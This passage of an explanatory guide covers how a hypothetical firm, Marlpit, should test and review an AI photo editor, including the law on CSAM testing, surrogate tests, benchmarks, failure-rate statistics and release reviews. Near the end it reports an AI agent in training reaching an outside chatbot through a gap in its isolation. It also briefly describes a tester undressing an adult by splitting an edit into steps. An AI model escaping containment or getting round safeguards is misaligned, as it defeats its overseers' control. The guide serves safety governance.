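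Marlpit can reduce the problem without giving up its right to set rules. It should publish every change with a date, tell banned users which rule they broke, and have someone who wasn't involved in the ban decide each appeal. Before launch, it could show the draft to a helpline for victims of image abuse, a drugs charity and a free-speech group. Every year, it should publish how many bans it issued under each rule and how many it reversed on appeal.

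## Testing for illegal output when the test may itself be illegal

The test for Marlpit's rule against undressing people is to count how many attempts succeed. A tester can run it on a photograph of an adult who has agreed to take part. But if an attempt on the classmate's photograph succeeded, the tester would have made an indecent image of a child, which would then be on Marlpit's servers.

Most other illegal output is easier to test. Staff can ask the assistant for a false accusation against an invented dentist, read the answer and delete it, because defamation requires a real victim. CSAM laws, by contrast, generally punish making or possessing an image, even if nobody else sees it.

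### How a test can break the law

In *R v Smith and Jayson* (2002), the English Court of Appeal held that making an indecent image of a child is a crime only if the person acts deliberately and knows that the image is, or is likely to be, of that kind. A user who edits a holiday picture and unexpectedly gets such an image would therefore have a good defence. A tester who requests one to check whether the AI editor refuses has a much weaker defence, because they know what the result might be. Even if the editor refuses, a prosecutor could call the request an attempt to commit the crime.

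English law allows people to make such images where necessary to prevent or investigate crime, but a company would take a serious risk by relying on that defence for routine product testing. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) describes companies as "legally blocked" from testing whether a model can produce CSAM, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images, or at significant legal risk if they do. As a result, they can't tell when their safeguards fail or whether a fix has worked. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, also warned the House of Lords that this testing could lead to prosecution, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

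Consent removes most of the difficulty of testing with images of adults. Marlpit can hire adult models who agree in writing to let testers try to undress them in photographs, and who know how long Marlpit will keep the results. It shouldn't ask its own employees, who may feel unable to refuse. The people it hires should also look clearly adult, since English law treats a realistic fake as showing a child if that is the predominant impression it gives.

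Requesting a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent is a crime in England, so testers who ask an image editor to make one from a celebrity's photograph could be breaking the law even if the editor refuses.

### Britain's power to authorise testers

Sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* are meant to remove this legal risk. They have been in force since 29 June 2026 and let the government make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. Those testers could investigate whether somebody built a tool to make illegal material, or check whether an ordinary tool can make it. The second purpose matters for Marlpit's editor. The Bill originally covered only investigations of CSAM image generators.

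The power doesn't protect a tester until ministers have written the regulations, got Parliament to approve them and authorised that tester. By early December 2026, ministers didn't appear to have made any regulations or authorised anybody. Marlpit's British staff should therefore assume that they face the same legal risk as before the Act.

The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) names AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes CSAM, as possible testers. It also promises that a group of experts will design safeguards against leaks and protect the wellbeing of researchers who see the images. Under the Act, authorisation can come with conditions and fees, and the regulations can make breaking the conditions a crime. A small company like Marlpit may find it easier to pay an authorised charity than to become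 a tester.

The scheme will cover the whole UK. The Scottish Parliament's *Third supplementary Legislative Consent Memorandum for the Crime and Policing Bill* reports that both governments wanted one system so that testers wouldn't face delays or different criteria in Scotland. It also notes that the two parliaments could have achieved consistency by coordinating separate regulations.

The defence has gaps. It can cover making indecent images of children, possessing a CSAM image generator, and creating or requesting fake intimate images of adults. But section 112 doesn't list the section 66I offence of making, adapting or supplying a tool for fake intimate images. A tester who retrained the editor to see how easily its safeguards could be removed might "adapt" such a tool, and would have to rely on the separate defence of having taken all reasonable steps. Section 112 also leaves out the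 terrorism offence of collecting information useful to terrorists, so a tester who saves a dangerous answer about explosives needs a reasonable excuse. A British authorisation also wouldn't protect Marlpit from American prosecutors if it ran the test on servers in Virginia.

The Act permits testing but doesn't require it. In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked what effect compulsory testing might have. The technology minister Kanishka Narayan pointed to existing law and the measures in the Bill, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

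### Recital 13 and the EU's national laws

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is the regulation that added the bans on CSAM and non-consensual intimate images. Its Recital 13 explains that the CSAM ban shouldn't prevent the use of an AI system where a "without right" defence applies under national law. Its examples include police work and "red-teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, if the aim is to check whether the system complies with the ban.

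The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse requires member states to punish people who make or possess CSAM "without right". It allows them to provide a defence for scientific or similar purposes but doesn't require one. German law, for example, has an exception for possession that serves only a professional duty. Marlpit would need a German lawyer to say whether product testing qualifies, and separate advice for every other country where its testers work.

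Recital 13 addresses only the AI Act's CSAM ban, which wouldn't stop Marlpit's laboratory tests anyway because the Act already exempts testing before release. National criminal law could still prohibit those tests, and a recital can't create a defence to a national crime. The recital will be more useful after launch, when Marlpit has to retest an editor that people are already using.

### No general exemption in the US

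American federal law has no general exemption for AI testers. It has a narrow defence for someone who possesses fewer than three illegal images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police, without showing them to anyone else. This could help an engineer who comes across one such image by accident, but not a company that planned hundreds of attempts to generate such images. The defence also covers only possession, not production. Companies have limited immunity for reporting CSAM to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, but not for producing it.

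Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal researcher at Stanford, has argued that this risk discourages companies from testing their models properly and that Congress should create a safe harbour, a rule protecting people who test in good faith. The PROACTIV AI Data Act, a bill that Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced in July 2025, would encourage developers to screen their training data for CSAM and would limit their liability when they do, but it wouldn't let them try to generate any.

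A broad safe harbour would carry risks. Each successful test creates another abusive image, possibly of a real child, and somebody may have to look at it. An offender could also claim to be a researcher. But *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), a guide by Thorn, an American non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, warns that if developers don't stress-test their models, "bad actors will do so regardless".

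Britain's approach of licensing named testers guards against people posing as researchers better than a general safe harbour would, because someone checks each tester first. It is also slower, and Britain still had no regulations under the power five months after it took effect. For child sexual abuse images, a short list of licensed testers still seems preferable, provided that small developers can hire one. A wider safe harbour would suit testers who find a flaw by accident and report it at once.

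### Tests that make no illegal image

Marlpit has to rely on surrogate tests until it can use an authorised tester. These tests avoid making any CSAM while estimating what the editor could do. Marlpit needs several of them because each leaves out part of the problem.

Marlpit can start by checking its training data. Software converts each picture into a short code, called a hash, and compares it with hashes of abuse images that investigators have already identified, so Marlpit's staff don't have to look at the pictures. In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory used this and related methods on LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to images that developers had used to train models such as Stable Diffusion. Thiel found 3,226 entries that appeared to lead to CSAM, and outside organisations confirmed about a thousand of them.

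Hash matching can show that a dataset contains known abuse images, but it misses images that no investigator has catalogued. Thorn explains that even without abuse images in their training data, some models can produce them by combining separate concepts, such as adult sexual content and ordinary pictures of children. It therefore advises developers to address the risk of having both kinds of material in the same training set.

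The next surrogate tests those components separately. Testers check whether the editor can produce nude images of consenting adults, and whether it can produce realistic images of fully clothed children in ordinary scenes. If it can do both, Marlpit should assume it could combine them. If it can't produce nudity at all, the combination is much less likely, at least until somebody retrains the model. The result is a judgement about capability, not a failure rate.

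Researchers can also study a harmless combination of concepts in place of the illegal one. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation by Text-to-Image Models* (2025), Ana-Maria Cretu and colleagues used a child wearing glasses. They removed images of children from the training data and measured how hard it was to get the model to produce this combination. Their detection software missed some of the children, and people needed only a few more attempts to produce it than with an unfiltered model. Filtering did not protect downloadable models, because users could retrain them to restore the concept. It also made the models worse at producing ordinary pictures of children.

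This is strong evidence against relying on data filtering alone, but weaker evidence about how often a particular editor would produce CSAM. Glasses are common in photographs, so a model may combine them with a child's face more easily than it would combine other things.

Refusals are easier to count because Marlpit can disconnect the image generator, send requests to the part of the system that decides whether to accept them, and record only "accept" or "refuse". The tester knows that no picture can result, which makes it much harder to argue that anyone was trying to make one. Testers can add lawful requests, such as a parent brightening a beach photograph, to measure over-refusal in the same run.

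Marlpit also needs to test its check on finished pictures, because a refusal test can't show what the editor would have drawn after accepting a request. A refusal test would also miss the harmless-looking "summer photo" request, which the editor is right to accept but which sometimes leads it to remove clothes. An organisation that lawfully holds abuse images, such as a police unit, could run Marlpit's classifier on them in its own secure system and send back only the scores. Those scores would show whether the classifier recognises existing material, though pictures from Marlpit's editor may look different.

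The system's overall failure rate depends on whether its checks tend to fail on the same attempts. Suppose the request check wrongly accepts 1% of forbidden requests, the editor carries out all of those, and the picture check misses 5% of the results. If the two checks fail independently, 5% of 1%, or 0.05%, of attempts succeed. But if the same unusual photographs cause both checks to fail, the rate could be as high as 1%. Marlpit can estimate the actual rate by running the whole system on photographs of its consenting adults. It still has to assume that the safeguards work at least as well for children, which is plausible if a separate check detects children's faces.

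Developers can draw on a safety protocol that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published with Thorn. AISI also plans further guidance for developers and platforms.

### What public benchmarks measure

Testing a model's text output is mostly lawful, so researchers can publish results that companies can compare. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, defamation, privacy and child sexual exploitation. It has 24,000 prompts, half public for practice and half hidden so developers can't train their models on the test. Other AI models check whether each answer breaks the benchmark's rules.

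A model earns the top grade, "excellent", only if fewer than 0.1% of its answers break the rules, or fewer than 12 answers to 12,000 prompts. The other grades depend on how the model compares with a reference built from smaller, openly available models. When MLCommons published the first results in December 2024, no model earned "excellent". Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models were "very good", OpenAI's GPT-4o was "good", and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, was "poor".

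Those grades measure how models respond to fairly direct requests. In October 2025, MLCommons released an early version of a second test, which adds techniques people use to get past safeguards. Safety scores fell by an average of about 20 percentage points for 39 text models and about 25 points for five models that also accept images. A company that reported only the first kind of score would mislead its managers about what a persistent user could do.

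AIR-Bench 2024 has 5,694 prompts across the 314 risk categories of the AIR taxonomy. A language model scores each response 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how fully the tested model refused. The highest refusal rate among the Claude models was about 90%, while Databricks' DBRX refused only about 15% of requests. AIR-Bench is better than AILuminate at finding a neglected subject because its categories are narrower. But it doesn't include matching harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

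All the models in these results are well behind the ones on sale in December 2026. Marlpit should run the tests on its own assistant, with the app's instructions and filters in place, and also test for over-refusal. None of these benchmarks measures the pictures an editor produces, so a good score for the assistant doesn't show whether the editor will undress people in pictures.

### How much 3,000 clean tests prove

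Suppose Marlpit's testers make 3,000 attempts to undress consenting adults and the editor blocks every one. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the editor failed once in every 1,000 attempts on average, the chance of no failures in 3,000 would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. The upper bound, the highest failure rate consistent with the result at the usual 95% confidence level, is therefore 0.1%.

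For *n* tests without a failure, the upper bound *p* solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. When *n* is large, *p* is very close to 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. Here it gives 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

Even a low failure rate can let through many illegal outputs when many people try. If users made 50,000 attempts a day to undress someone, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 50 successes a day. At that rate, a single user who tried 1,000 times would have a chance of 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once.

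| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate | Successes a day in 50,000 attempts | Chance that 1,000 tries succeed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | Up to 500 | Up to almost 100% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Up to 50 | Up to 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Up to 5 | Up to 10% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | Up to 1 every two days | Up to 1% |

Marlpit may get far fewer attempts than this. At 100 attempts a month, a failure rate of 0.1% would produce about one fake nude every ten months. The test result is the same in both cases, so whoever decides on the release also needs an estimate of how many attempts users will make.

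The rule of three also shows that a small benchmark category can prove little. AIR-Bench has about 18 prompts per category, so a model that refuses all 18 could still fail about 15% of the time on that subject. China's standard accepts a model if 90% of its answers are clean, which allows a failure rate 100 times Marlpit's bound of 0.1%.

If one of the 3,000 attempts succeeds, the upper bound rises to about 0.16%. Marlpit can't fix the flaw behind that success and then report the other 2,999 attempts as a test with no successes. It has to test the repaired editor again, preferably with new requests, because the repair may block only the request that succeeded.

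### Why determined users break the assumptions

The calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of what users will try, that each test has the same chance of failing regardless of the other results, and that testers notice every failure. Marlpit's tests could easily violate all three assumptions. If the 3,000 attempts consist of 30 requests tried on 100 photographs each, and the wording decides whether a request gets through, Marlpit has effectively run closer to 30 tests, which would raise the upper bound to about 10%. If the software that counts nude pictures misses half of them, the bound for 3,000 independent tests doubles to 0.2%.

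Determined users cause more trouble because they don't choose requests at random. They learn from each refusal, change the request and try again, so their later attempts are more likely to work. They also tell other people what worked. Suppose the safeguards always block 999 of every 1,000 kinds of request and never block the other one. In a random test, 0.1% of requests would get through, but anyone who had read about the successful request in a forum could make fake nude images of as many people as they liked.

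Marlpit should therefore report the failure rate for ordinary requests, with its upper bound. It should also report how long skilled testers needed to get their first success, and how easily somebody else could repeat it. If an expert needs three weeks to get past one editor's safeguards and a student needs an afternoon to get past another's, the first editor's safeguards are much better, even if both editors pass the same 3,000 tests.

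### When a rare failure is "reproducible"

These numbers matter in law because the EU bans releasing a general editor only if the forbidden output is "reproducible" and other conditions are met. Engineers can use that word to mean that exactly the same output can be produced again. An image model usually starts from random noise, and a tester who saves the seed, the number that generated the noise, can often get the identical picture. In that sense almost any failure is reproducible, including one that ordinary users would never see twice because they can't choose the seed.

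A regulator is more likely to ask whether users can get this kind of picture again by trying. A request that works every time clearly meets that test, however rare it is among all possible requests. A failure that happens at random is harder to classify. At a rate of 0.1%, a user who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 26% chance of succeeding at least twice. If the editor produces 50 fake nudes a day, Marlpit will struggle to convince anyone that the outcome isn't reproducible just because nobody can predict which attempts will work.

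Three thousand clean tests alone don't show that a failure can't be repeated, but Marlpit could still comply with the ban if its safeguards are adequate.

When a test on a consenting adult fails, Marlpit should repeat the same request many times. Twenty repeats without another failure rule out only a failure rate above about 14%. Lowering that figure to 1% takes about 300 repeats without a failure.

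If a picture appears to show a child, testers should stop, lock the file without copying it or showing it to colleagues, and call the lawyer Marlpit has named in advance. The lawyer can decide how to preserve or delete the file and whom to tell, since US law requires online services to report apparent CSAM and other countries have their own rules. Marlpit should assume the failure can be reproduced, without trying to reproduce it, and keep the feature switched off until it has fixed the cause.

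## Setting up the internal review

Marlpit now has an inventory, legal verdicts, a use policy and test results, but someone still has to decide whether to release the photo editor. Unless the company assigns that decision, whoever controls the launch date will make it. At Marlpit that is the head of product, who has spent a year promising the editor to customers.

### What starts a review

A new model or feature needs a review. So does a launch in a new country, because the law differs, and so does a new group of customers or way of access. If Marlpit starts selling its existing editor to schools, no code has to change, but thousands of pupils with pictures of their classmates will have access to it. Some smaller changes are easy to miss. An engineer may loosen a filter after complaints about blocked holiday pictures, or the marketing team may rewrite a slogan and change the product's intended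 purpose.

A full review of every change would be slow, and staff would look for ways to exempt their own changes. Microsoft has this problem on a much larger scale. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), staff submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for review in the year to June 2026, or about ten every working day. Employees answer a few factual questions, and software then assigns each case the requirements that fit its risk.

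A separate Microsoft programme for "Sensitive Uses" handled more than 450 cases in the same year. A case qualifies if foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Marlpit's editor would surely qualify, because a fake nude can do serious psychological harm to the person it shows.

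Marlpit can sort its own changes with five questions:

1. Can the product now make or change something that it couldn't before?
2. Will a new country, age group or type of customer get it, or will people reach it in a new way?
3. Does the change affect an inventory row with a severity of 5?
4. Does it retrain the model, or remove or weaken a safeguard?
5. Does it alter how Marlpit describes the product?

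Any "yes" leads to a full review. If every answer is "no", an engineer from another team can approve the change within a day. The questions are about facts because someone who wants to launch soon is likely to answer "no" to "Is this risky?"

People can still get a factual question wrong, so somebody should recheck one in ten of these quick approvals. Small changes can also add up to a large one, so Marlpit should give a feature a full review after ten quick approvals, even if each change looked harmless.

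### Who sits on it

Five people are enough for Marlpit's internal review: a chair, a lawyer, the person who ran the tests, the head of the photo-editing team and the person who answers complaints. Companies often leave out complaints staff, even though the other reviewers may never have talked to a victim.

The lawyer is a reasonable choice to chair the review, because lawyers understand the offences and a company can often keep legal advice confidential in court. But Marlpit may need to produce the record to prove that it took all reasonable steps, and it can't easily rely on a document while keeping it secret. Lawyers also tend to focus on whether a use is lawful, but some of the hardest decisions concern lawful uses, such as making nude pictures of consenting adults.

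Product staff know what the editor does and can fix it quickly, but their bosses judge them on what they launch. The best chair for Marlpit is someone outside both product and legal, such as an operations director whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch date. If the company has nobody like that, it should choose the lawyer, because the product manager's conflict of interest is worse. The two sides share the job at the top of Microsoft's programme, where Brad Smith, the company's president and a lawyer, leads the Responsible AI Council with Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer.

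### What the reviewers read

The reviewers should get the evidence three days before they meet. They need the inventory rows, the verdicts, the rules in the use policy, the draft advertising and the full test report, including failures and the lawful requests that the safeguards blocked. They also need a list of unanswered questions.

Microsoft's account of testing its image generators, MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2, shows a good order for this evidence. For Image-1, the team first tested the model without filters, and it produced some harmful pictures. They then switched on filters for requests and pictures, attacked the filtered version with their own prompts, and ran a public benchmark. Finally, they tested child safety and found the model could add children to scenes where the prompt only implied them, such as "people jumping on a trampoline". They made the filter more sensitive and accepted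 that it would block more harmless pictures.

Testing in this order shows reviewers how much depends on each safeguard. If the raw model readily makes fake nudes of people and only one filter blocks them, a single software fault could let users generate them. But Microsoft published few numbers. Its staff looked at more than 2,000 pictures from Image-2 and judged "only a very small number" potentially harmful, which could mean three or 30. Marlpit's reviewers should see the exact count.

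They should also agree on a pass mark before the tests begin, because reviewers who choose one after seeing the results will be tempted to choose one that the editor has already met. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to predetermined levels of performance that indicate when a model may have reached a dangerous capability, although it doesn't publish them. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having reached that point because the company couldn't rule out that it had. Marlpit might require no successes in 3,000 varied attempts to undress consenting adults, none by two skilled testers in five days, and safeguards that block no more than 5% of lawful edits.

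### What published procedures require

Two international standards cover this kind of review. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. To meet them, a company has to assess risks and effects on people, assign responsibilities, keep records and audit itself, and an outside auditor can certify that it does. ISO/IEC 42005, from 2025, gives guidance on the impact assessment, including when to do one, which uses count as sensitive or restricted, who approves the result and how to record it. It also covers foreseeable misuse. It only makes recommendations, so a company can't get a certificate for following it.

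| Procedure | What it requires or recommends | Who can refuse a release | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Factual questions that sort cases by risk; extra review for sensitive uses | Unclear; its Office of Responsible AI guides product teams | How many releases reviewers refused or delayed |
| OpenAI | A safety review before staff use and another before public release | Company leaders; a board committee can also halt releases | The performance levels that signal danger |
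| Partnership on AI | Rules on when not to release; a written record of test methods, results and limitations | Each company decides | Whether a company follows it, unless the company chooses to reveal this |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Documented assessments, assigned roles, internal audits | Each company decides | Companies' own assessments; the standard itself is only for sale |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | A process for assessing, approving and recording impacts | Each company decides | As for 42001 |

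Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reported in 2023 that Microsoft claimed to have declined to build and deploy specific AI applications. Without a count of these refusals, outsiders can't tell whether the review often changes what Microsoft releases.

An ISO certificate can show that Marlpit has a procedure and follows it, but a company could follow its procedure perfectly and still release an editor that undresses people. A large customer may ask for the certificate anyway, and preparing for it would force Marlpit to assign responsibilities it has left vague.

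OpenAI's framework has the most detailed rules for accepting risk, but it covers only four kinds of severe harm: cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control over a model. One of its benchmarks is an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage, and a fake nude of a classmate falls far short of that. OpenAI's use policy bans such pictures, but a company that copied only the framework would have no procedure for the worst row in Marlpit's inventory.

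### One gate or several

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides the handling of a model into research, staff use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move between these stages.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it can't yet count on a model's training to prevent harm. Staff use is much riskier, since the model can then reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. Before allowing it, OpenAI tests whether the model gets around restrictions and how easily people can monitor it. It also replays records of earlier coding work to see how the model behaves. Before public release, it adds automated attacks and, for its most capable models, tests by outsiders.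 It also reviews the warnings from its monitors during staff use.

Marlpit's editor can't do much damage while 40 employees use it on their own holiday pictures. A staff stage is worthwhile because it takes little effort and will reveal accidents, such as the editor removing clothes in response to the "summer photo" request. It won't reveal much about deliberate misuse, because few employees will try to undress a stranger in a photo while their colleagues are watching. Marlpit therefore needs a light check before staff use, a full review before public release and another full review before adding the editor to the API.

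The public stage can also be gradual. Microsoft gave Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, to early users in March 2026 and released it generally in June. The company first offered its health assistant, Copilot Health, to selected American adults, a group similar to the people it had studied before launch. Marlpit could similarly open the editor first in countries whose languages its testers speak.

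A gradual release still needs strong protection against the worst uses. If one of the first thousand users uses the model to undress a colleague in a photo, she is harmed even if Marlpit is still learning. The safeguards against undressing have to pass testing before anyone outside the company gets access.

### A veto or advice

Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the company's leaders can approve or reject, with oversight from a board committee. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the group can recommend approval, further tests or stronger protections.

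The board committee can halt releases, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group. The group quotes the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testifying in court that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. In many other cases, the committee had asked for more information before its final review. There may have been only two formal requests because the company's leaders usually wait until a model is ready, or because the committee rarely objects.

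People who think the reviewer should only advise argue that a reviewer with a veto will refuse too often, because people will blame the reviewer for a harmful product but won't notice a useful one that was never released. Managers who answer for the whole company may weigh these risks more fairly. But managers can easily ignore advice in the week before a launch, and the people a bad release would hurt aren't at the meeting.

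Marlpit can limit the veto to certain grounds. The lawyer can block a release that the law prohibits, and the head of testing can block one that scored below the pass mark or was not tested. On everything else, the members advise and the chair decides. If a member disputes the outcome, the chief executive and a non-executive director hear both sides within two working days. The feature stays off in the meantime so that delay doesn't favour whoever wants to launch.

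The chief executive may overrule the head of testing, but only in writing, with reasons and a copy to the board. To overturn the lawyer's veto, the company needs a written opinion from an outside lawyer. These records also give managers a reason to be careful, since those who consent to the company committing the English toolmaking offence are guilty of it too.

Some products should be stopped even if managers want them. In its report to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, an international scheme for companies to describe how they manage AI risks, Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it identifies a risk under its framework for the most capable models that it can't sufficiently reduce. Marlpit should write a similar rule before it has a finished product to defend. The rule could say, "If skilled testers can repeatedly use the model to undress a consenting adult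 in an image, clothing edits stay off."

### Reviewers from outside

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) announces that four organisations that study or test AI (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) will examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement has rules for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. In the past year, Microsoft used ten outside firms for general testing, and eight firms and government institutes for specialist subjects such as biological weapons.

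These outsiders mostly supply evidence, and the companies make the decision. That seems a sensible division for Marlpit too. Outsiders are more likely to try something that nobody at Marlpit thought of, and their jobs don't depend on the launch. But they know less about the product, and a firm that wants another contract may soften its findings. Marlpit should pay the testers regardless of what they find, and let them send their report straight to the reviewers rather than through the photo-editing team.

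Marlpit could also invite someone from a helpline for victims of image abuse to join the review. That person would know how abusers behave, but the helpline may not want its name associated with a commercial launch. In that case, Marlpit could ask for written comments and add them to the evidence.

### What happens to reviews inside companies

*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), by Michael Madaio and colleagues, draws on work with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. Their efforts to make AI fair often depended on individual enthusiasts and had no formal process. The practitioners thought a checklist could support these people, but feared that colleagues would just tick the boxes.

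In *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations. Many described companies that acted only after outside pressure, such as bad press, and that didn't reward staff for preventing harm. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues found similar problems among employees responsible for AI ethics. Launches took priority, managers wanted metrics for things that were hard to measure, frequent reorganisations broke up working relationships, and employees who objected took a personal risk.

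The closest thing to a measurement comes from Stanford University, which made some AI research grants conditional on an ethics review. In 2021, Michael Bernstein and colleagues reported on the first 41 proposals. In a survey, 58% of the researchers said the review had influenced their project's design. This is encouraging, but the result is self-reported. Stanford could also withhold the money until researchers took part, a power that an advisory review in a company doesn't have over a product team.

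None of these studies compared the harm from reviewed and unreviewed products, and the interviews are mostly about fairness. They still suggest some precautions that take little effort. Marlpit should put the review in the launch schedule from the start, keep its records where they won't be lost in a reorganisation, and protect people who object. Microsoft updated its whistleblower policy over the past year to cover concerns about AI.

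### A completed decision record

Suppose Marlpit's reviewers have met and decided about changing people in photographs. Their record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Feature | Changing a person's clothes, body or face in a photograph |
| Intended purpose | Trying outfits and hairstyles on your own pictures. Marketing has dropped "Restyle anyone in any photo" |
| Worst foreseeable use | A pupil removes a classmate's clothes and shares the picture |
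| Verdict: EU | Outfit changes: prohibited unless safeguarded. Undressing someone without consent: prohibited |
| Verdict: UK (English law) | The same as in the EU, with a stricter nudity check that also blocks underwear |
| Verdict: US | Outfit changes: lawful. Undressing someone without consent: prohibited, including in states where private creation may be legal |
| Verdict: China | Undressing someone: prohibited. Marlpit isn't offering any part of the feature there |
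| Safeguards | Refusal training; a check on the request; a nudity check on the finished picture; no clothing or body edits on anyone who looks under 18; a report form for people without accounts; an off switch |
| Tests before repairs | Failed. "Make this look like a summer photo" removed clothes in 6 of 20 tries. A skilled tester undressed an adult on the fourth day by splitting the edit into small steps |
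| Tests after repairs | Passed. No successes in 3,000 new attempts on consenting adults, and none by two new skilled testers in five days |
| Test of the age check | Testers asked for ordinary changes of clothing on 1,000 pictures of children. The check blocked 996 and missed four pictures of 16- and 17-year-olds |
| Lawful edits blocked | 21 of 500 swimwear and sports pictures (4.2%). 60 of 500 outfit changes by adults aged 18 to 25 (12%), which is above the 5% limit; accepted to protect teenagers |
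| Remaining risk | At the expected 100 attempts a month, up to about one fake nude every ten months. A trick that spreads online could make this much worse. Some older teenagers will get past the age check and depend on the other safeguards |
| Decision | Release in the app, to people with accounts, in the EU, UK and US. No API access and no "beachwear" preset |
| Disagreement | The head of photo editing wanted API access at launch because two customers had asked for it. The head of testing refused because nobody had tested the editor inside another company's app. The chief executive upheld the refusal |
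| When this decision stops being valid | More than 1,000 attempts a month, one confirmed fake nude, a retrained model, or a relevant change in the law |
| Owner | The head of the photo-editing team |
| Review date | 15 March 2027, or earlier if the decision stops being valid |

The age rule makes the testing safer. The editor refuses every change to a child's clothing, so testers can check the rule by asking for a red jumper and never have to request anything illegal. The rule also stops a 15-year-old from trying on a jacket, which seems a small loss.

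The entry on when the decision stops being valid comes from OpenAI's framework. The company documents why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions could invalidate that reasoning. Recording these conditions is better than setting only a review date, which won't help if attempts increase tenfold in the first week.

A record can also take the form of a safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes these as structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, like those used in other safety-critical industries, and OpenAI's own as still an aspiration. Marlpit doesn't need a full safety case for a photo editor, but its reviewers should be able to explain how the evidence leads to the decision. They should describe the remaining risk as "up to one fake nude every ten months" rather than just "low", which doesn't explain anything.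 The specific estimate makes people uncomfortable, but it gives the board a claim it can disagree with.

### What reopens a decision

Events after release can undermine different parts of the record, so Marlpit doesn't have to repeat the whole review each time:

| Event | Who should notice | What Marlpit does |
|---|---|---|
| A new law or new official guidance | The lawyer, who checks every market monthly | Rewrites the affected verdicts and checks whether the safeguards still satisfy them |
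| A credible report of a fake nude | Complaints staff | Switches off clothing edits, finds the cause, and tests the repair on consenting adults |
| A new or retrained model | The engineers | Runs every test again |
| A published trick for getting past the safeguards | The head of testing | Tries it on a consenting adult within a day |
| More than 1,000 attempts a month | Software that counts refusals | Recalculates the remaining risk and takes it back to the reviewers |
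| A new country, customer group or way of access | The sales team | Holds a full review |

Marlpit can already foresee some of these. The European Commission still has to finish its guidelines on the new EU bans, and ministers could bring the pending British offence for CSAM tools into force. If Marlpit adds a public gallery, online-safety laws may require a separate risk assessment.

The risks of a changed model are easier to underestimate. Partnership on AI advises developers to renew their governance when an update greatly expands what a model can do, poses new risks or opens up new uses, such as when a text model gains video or a model gains access to live databases. But an update can also make a model worse at refusing without adding any ability. If Marlpit retrains the editor to follow instructions more closely, the editor may also become more likely to comply with "remove the jacket,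 then the shirt". Test results from the old model therefore don't apply to the updated one, even if the change looks small.

Most complaints won't lead Marlpit to reopen its review. Microsoft's security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, and about one in 18 became a full AI safety or security case. Marlpit needs someone to sort its reports, and a rule that a person replies the same day to any report of a sexual picture.

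Stopping a feature should also take less agreement than releasing it. 日本時事新聞 reported that on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through a gap in its isolation. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI now has a central control that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, regardless of what individual researchers have written into their own programs.

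Marlpit's on-call engineer should be able to act alone, at any hour, to switch off clothing edits without first proving that the report is true. If the report turns out to be false, some users will have lost a feature for a few hours. Only the reviewers can switch clothing edits back on.

### A version for five people

A company with five employees can't have a five-person review with an independent chair. Some of the law takes company size into account. Under Article 99 of the AI Act, the maximum fine for a small or medium-sized company is the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover. For a banned practice, the maximum would be €140,000 for a start-up with a turnover of €2 million, and at least €35 million for a large company. The English toolmaking offence has no exception for small companies.

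The most effective step for such a company is to release fewer features. If its photo editor changes only backgrounds and lettering, and a filter rejects any edit that touches a person, most of the frightening uses can be removed from the inventory. The founders may hate this, because customers ask for edits to people, but they can add that feature once they can pay for the tests.

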